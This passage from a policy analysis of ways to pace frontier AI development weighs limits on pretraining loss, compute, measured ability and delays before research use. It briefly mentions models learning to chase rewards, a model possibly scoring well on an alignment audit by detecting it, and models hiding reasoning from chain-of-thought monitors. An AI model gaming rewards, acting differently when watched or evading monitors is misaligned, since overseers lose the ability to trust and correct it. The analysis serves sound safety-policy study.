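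**A limit on pretraining may push companies towards riskier training.** If companies can't improve the pretrained model, they will probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps with smaller and cheaper models. They could also move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not apply. Kaplan thinks heavy reinforcement learning is the more dangerous option, because a mistake in one reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and found evidence that faulty ones had contributed to some recent incidents.

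He supported this with automated alignment audits of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so it may have scored lowest because it was better at detecting the audit. That explanation is hard to rule out with only four models from one company, and Kaplan called the evidence preliminary.

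The study of o3 checkpoints is probably better evidence for his concern, because it followed one model through a single run and found that later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Neither result settles the comparison. Stronger pretraining appears to weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, and more reinforcement learning appears to strengthen reward-seeking, so limiting either may shift the risk to the other. Kaplan answers that better pretraining also produces better monitors, but this helps only if the monitors improve at least as fast as the models' ability to hide things from them.

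### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures:

- Overall ability after all training, using an index such as Epoch's.
- Ability to evade monitoring, using tests designed for that purpose.
- How much AI speeds up AI research, including how far people are still involved in it.

He wants embedded evaluators to test the strongest internal models, since these could accelerate research before the public knows they exist. Anthropic's November model, for instance, scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest it had released. A limit that applied only to released models would not have covered that increase.

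凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how these measures could work with another of Amodei's proposals, under which a company would wait a set period after training a frontier model before using it to develop more capable AI. Evaluators could take the measurements during that period.

The combination covers much more than loss does, but each part has its own weakness. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method, so companies would keep disputing whether they had exceeded a limit of, say, 2. Anthropic's capability index is unsuitable as a shared standard in its current form. It uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration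 but OpenAI's models in their public one. A shared index would need a neutral operator and equal effort to get the best performance from each company's models.

### Making losses comparable

Comparing developers' published losses without adjustment would be badly misleading. Anthropic's run from 0.313 for the first Claude, in March 2023, to 0.225 for its November 2026 model. A common limit of 0.70 applied to the published figures would have stopped Anthropic before it released its first model, while OpenAI could still train a model stronger than GPT-6.2 Astra.

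The two companies measured loss on different text, and Anthropic splits text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 190. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.59.

Dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes removes this difference, and both models then score 0.19. Several OpenAI staff replied to Davidmanheim, correctly, that the adjustment was easy, and added that Pachocki had not yet made a specific proposal. But Davidmanheim's complaint was about fairness, that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

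The choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI's test set is small and consists of code, and newer models train on more code than older ones. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might partly be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as possible but doubtful, and mentions that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Ivanov's results are reassuring about the choice of text, because the losses he measured for open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix were strongly correlated.

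A shared test would also need enough text. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5. To measure the average with a standard error of 0.003, about a tenth of the distance from OpenAI's November model to 0.70, evaluators need at least 250,000 tokens. They would need more in practice, because tokens in the same document are not independent. An evaluator could run the test like this:

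1. Collect new text and code written after every model's training data ends. Keep it secret, and replace it before each round.
2. Run the same scoring program inside each company on the pretrained model, and divide the total loss by the number of bytes.
3. Score an older model from the same company on the same text. If both models do unusually badly, the text is probably harder than before.
4. Give the new model a short burst of ordinary next-token training on unrelated text. If its loss drops sharply, the company had probably left it artificially high.
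5. Check whether the finished model is much more capable than its pretraining loss would suggest. Better post-training may explain this, but the company should have to show that it does.

The fourth check treats a poor loss as a possible failure to bring out the model's best performance, which is also how testers should treat a low score on a dangerous ability. It would catch a missing letter Z fairly easily. Text diffusion models do not predict one token after another, so they would need a different test.

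### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov's estimate that open models at a fixed loss still improve 52 percent as fast as the best open models puts a number on the main objection to a limit on loss. It comes from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted a simple formula:

$$\text{capability score} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

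The loss is that of the underlying pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokens. The constant $c$ measures how much scores rise each year among models with equal loss, and is estimated at 6.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52 percent (interval 35 to 75).

If the result applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. That would still be useful, because a developer that now needs 3.6 months for a fourfold step would have about seven, enough time for several kinds of test that don't currently fit.

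The formula explains 90 percent of the variation in scores, but the sample is only 19 models and leaves out one large model that did not fit on the available machine. More importantly, no company in the sample was under a limit on loss. Ivanov warns that the trend may not hold if post-training and longer thinking are the only ways left to improve. With pretraining blocked, companies would move people and compute to those methods, so progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up. The estimate that a limit on loss could by itself halve the pace of progress is therefore optimistic.

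### What else a shared limit could cover

Instead of loss, companies or governments could limit the compute used to make models more capable, the models' measured ability, or how soon a company may use a new model in its own research.

| Limit on | Who could verify it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Embedded evaluators with a secret test set | Make the loss look worse; move progress into reinforcement learning |
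| Compute for capability work | Auditors with access to records of how the company uses its chips | Label capability work as something else; get more out of the compute that remains |
| Measured ability | A government body or outside evaluators, testing internal models | Submit a model without its best tools, prompts or post-training |
| Delay before use in AI research | Auditors who can see which models staff and agents use | Describe AI research as ordinary product work; keep improving an old model under the same name |

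An advantage of limiting compute is that machines and electricity are hard to hide. But a limit on the size of each training run would do little now. According to 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above that figure, even if it put no limits on its own research. Compute is still essential, but companies use much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

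A limit on capability work as a whole would avoid this problem. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggest requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check that the company published all its code and results, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether a project really was safety research. This could work because a company has little reason to make advances that it must immediately give to competitors.

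A company could get around the scheme by selling answers cheaply to a friendly partner that used them to create training data. Efficiency gains would also weaken the limit, since methods that improve threefold a year make up for a tenfold cut in compute in about two years. The limit therefore has to tighten over time, and Lifland and colleagues propose that the government adjust it using direct measurements of models' abilities.

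Ability is closest to what people want to control, but a company could evade a direct limit on it by delaying a model's post-training until after the official test. Kaplan argues that ability is harder to fake than loss, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie to its auditors. That is true of products, but the models that matter most for pacing are internal, so delaying their post-training would not lose any sales. Evaluators would need to choose when to test the model and do the elicitation themselves.

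The fourth option is to let companies build stronger models but restrict how they use them. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing a company to automate its research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the newest models would have about 5.6 times as much of it as those older models, and at hundredfold growth about 32 times as much. Amodei's version involves a delay of days, which would give evaluators some time but barely slow the cycle. Even at hundredfold growth, effective compute increases by only 9 percent in a week.

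Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself, with independent assessors estimating each company's contribution. This would let a company go faster when it has strong evidence of safety. Their example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk per month, which compounds to about 11 percent a year and does not seem cautious. They also admit that such estimates are subjective, which makes this option the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

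Loss has one practical advantage over ability and risk, because a company can watch it throughout a run and stop almost exactly at the limit. It would make sense to use loss to decide when to stop a run, measured ability to catch progress from post-training, and a delay on research use to leave time for both measurements. Evading all three would be far harder than evading any one of them, especially with evaluators already inside the company. Larsen and colleagues also think a limit on loss would be good, though weaker than other proposals, and could form part of the best package.

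### Objections to pacing led by companies

Some critics object less to the measure than to relying on companies to apply it themselves. A voluntary limit is most tempting to break when it starts to matter, because the first company to cross it gains an advantage over those still waiting. The leading companies have also dropped the numerical triggers for testing from their own policies. The September accord with the White House gives them a forum for setting standards, and Altman has suggested discussing perplexity there, but the accord doesn't make any limit enforceable.

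Governments could provide the missing enforcement and remove much of the antitrust problem. Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could require companies to pace development now, with almost no preparation, though preparing would make it cheaper and more effective. Their simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which auditors could enforce by checking that all compute goes to outside customers.

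Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, which lets opponents attack things that supporters don't want and lets supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. He expects governments to try to pace AI sooner or later, and to use a flawed method if nobody has developed a better one. He also thinks a full pause would be a mistake, because development might resume later under worse conditions.

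Other critics want to go further. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that limiting which models companies create is a fundamentally bad way to pace AI, because companies would keep discovering better algorithms while they waited and could jump ahead as soon as the limit rose. He preferred limits on compute, followed by delays before use. He also doubted that anyone could get strong evidence that it was safe to resume. Davidmanheim agreed that a limit only on pretraining was not enough, and would begin with a complete stop to training until there were agreed rules.

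Algorithms that accumulate while a limit is in place are also a serious problem for staged scaling. Suppose companies wait a year at a limit while their methods improve threefold. When the limit rises, the same hardware will produce a model with three times the effective compute, so before adding any chips, they should take most of the precautions they would take for a fourfold step. A shared limit would work better if it rose in small steps and companies had to test again after each one.

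### The argument about China

The most common objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would catch up. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down enough to be safe, keep restrictions on chip exports, and seek an understanding with China. The White House has already taken a small step toward such an understanding with a hotline for reporting incidents.

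Lifland and colleagues think the objection leaves out how much Chinese companies depend on American ones. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation, and they can steal algorithms or the models themselves. If American companies slow down, there will be less to copy or steal, so Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese progress to slow as well.

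The effect of a limit on the American lead depends on how much Chinese progress would also slow. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a limit halves their speed. If Chinese companies continue at the old American pace, they catch up in 12 months. If they slow to three quarters of that pace, they catch up in 24 months. If they slow to half, the gap stays the same. Nobody has a good estimate of which case is closest to reality, and the answer probably depends on how well the chip restrictions work.

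Theft could undermine all three cases. Stein-Perlman pointed out that if American companies develop better algorithms during a pause and China steals them, the pause will probably end at once. The danger grows as companies hold back more of what they develop, such as the strong internal models that both OpenAI and Anthropic had by November. Companies therefore need stronger security before a long pause, or they may only save their rivals the expense of doing the research.
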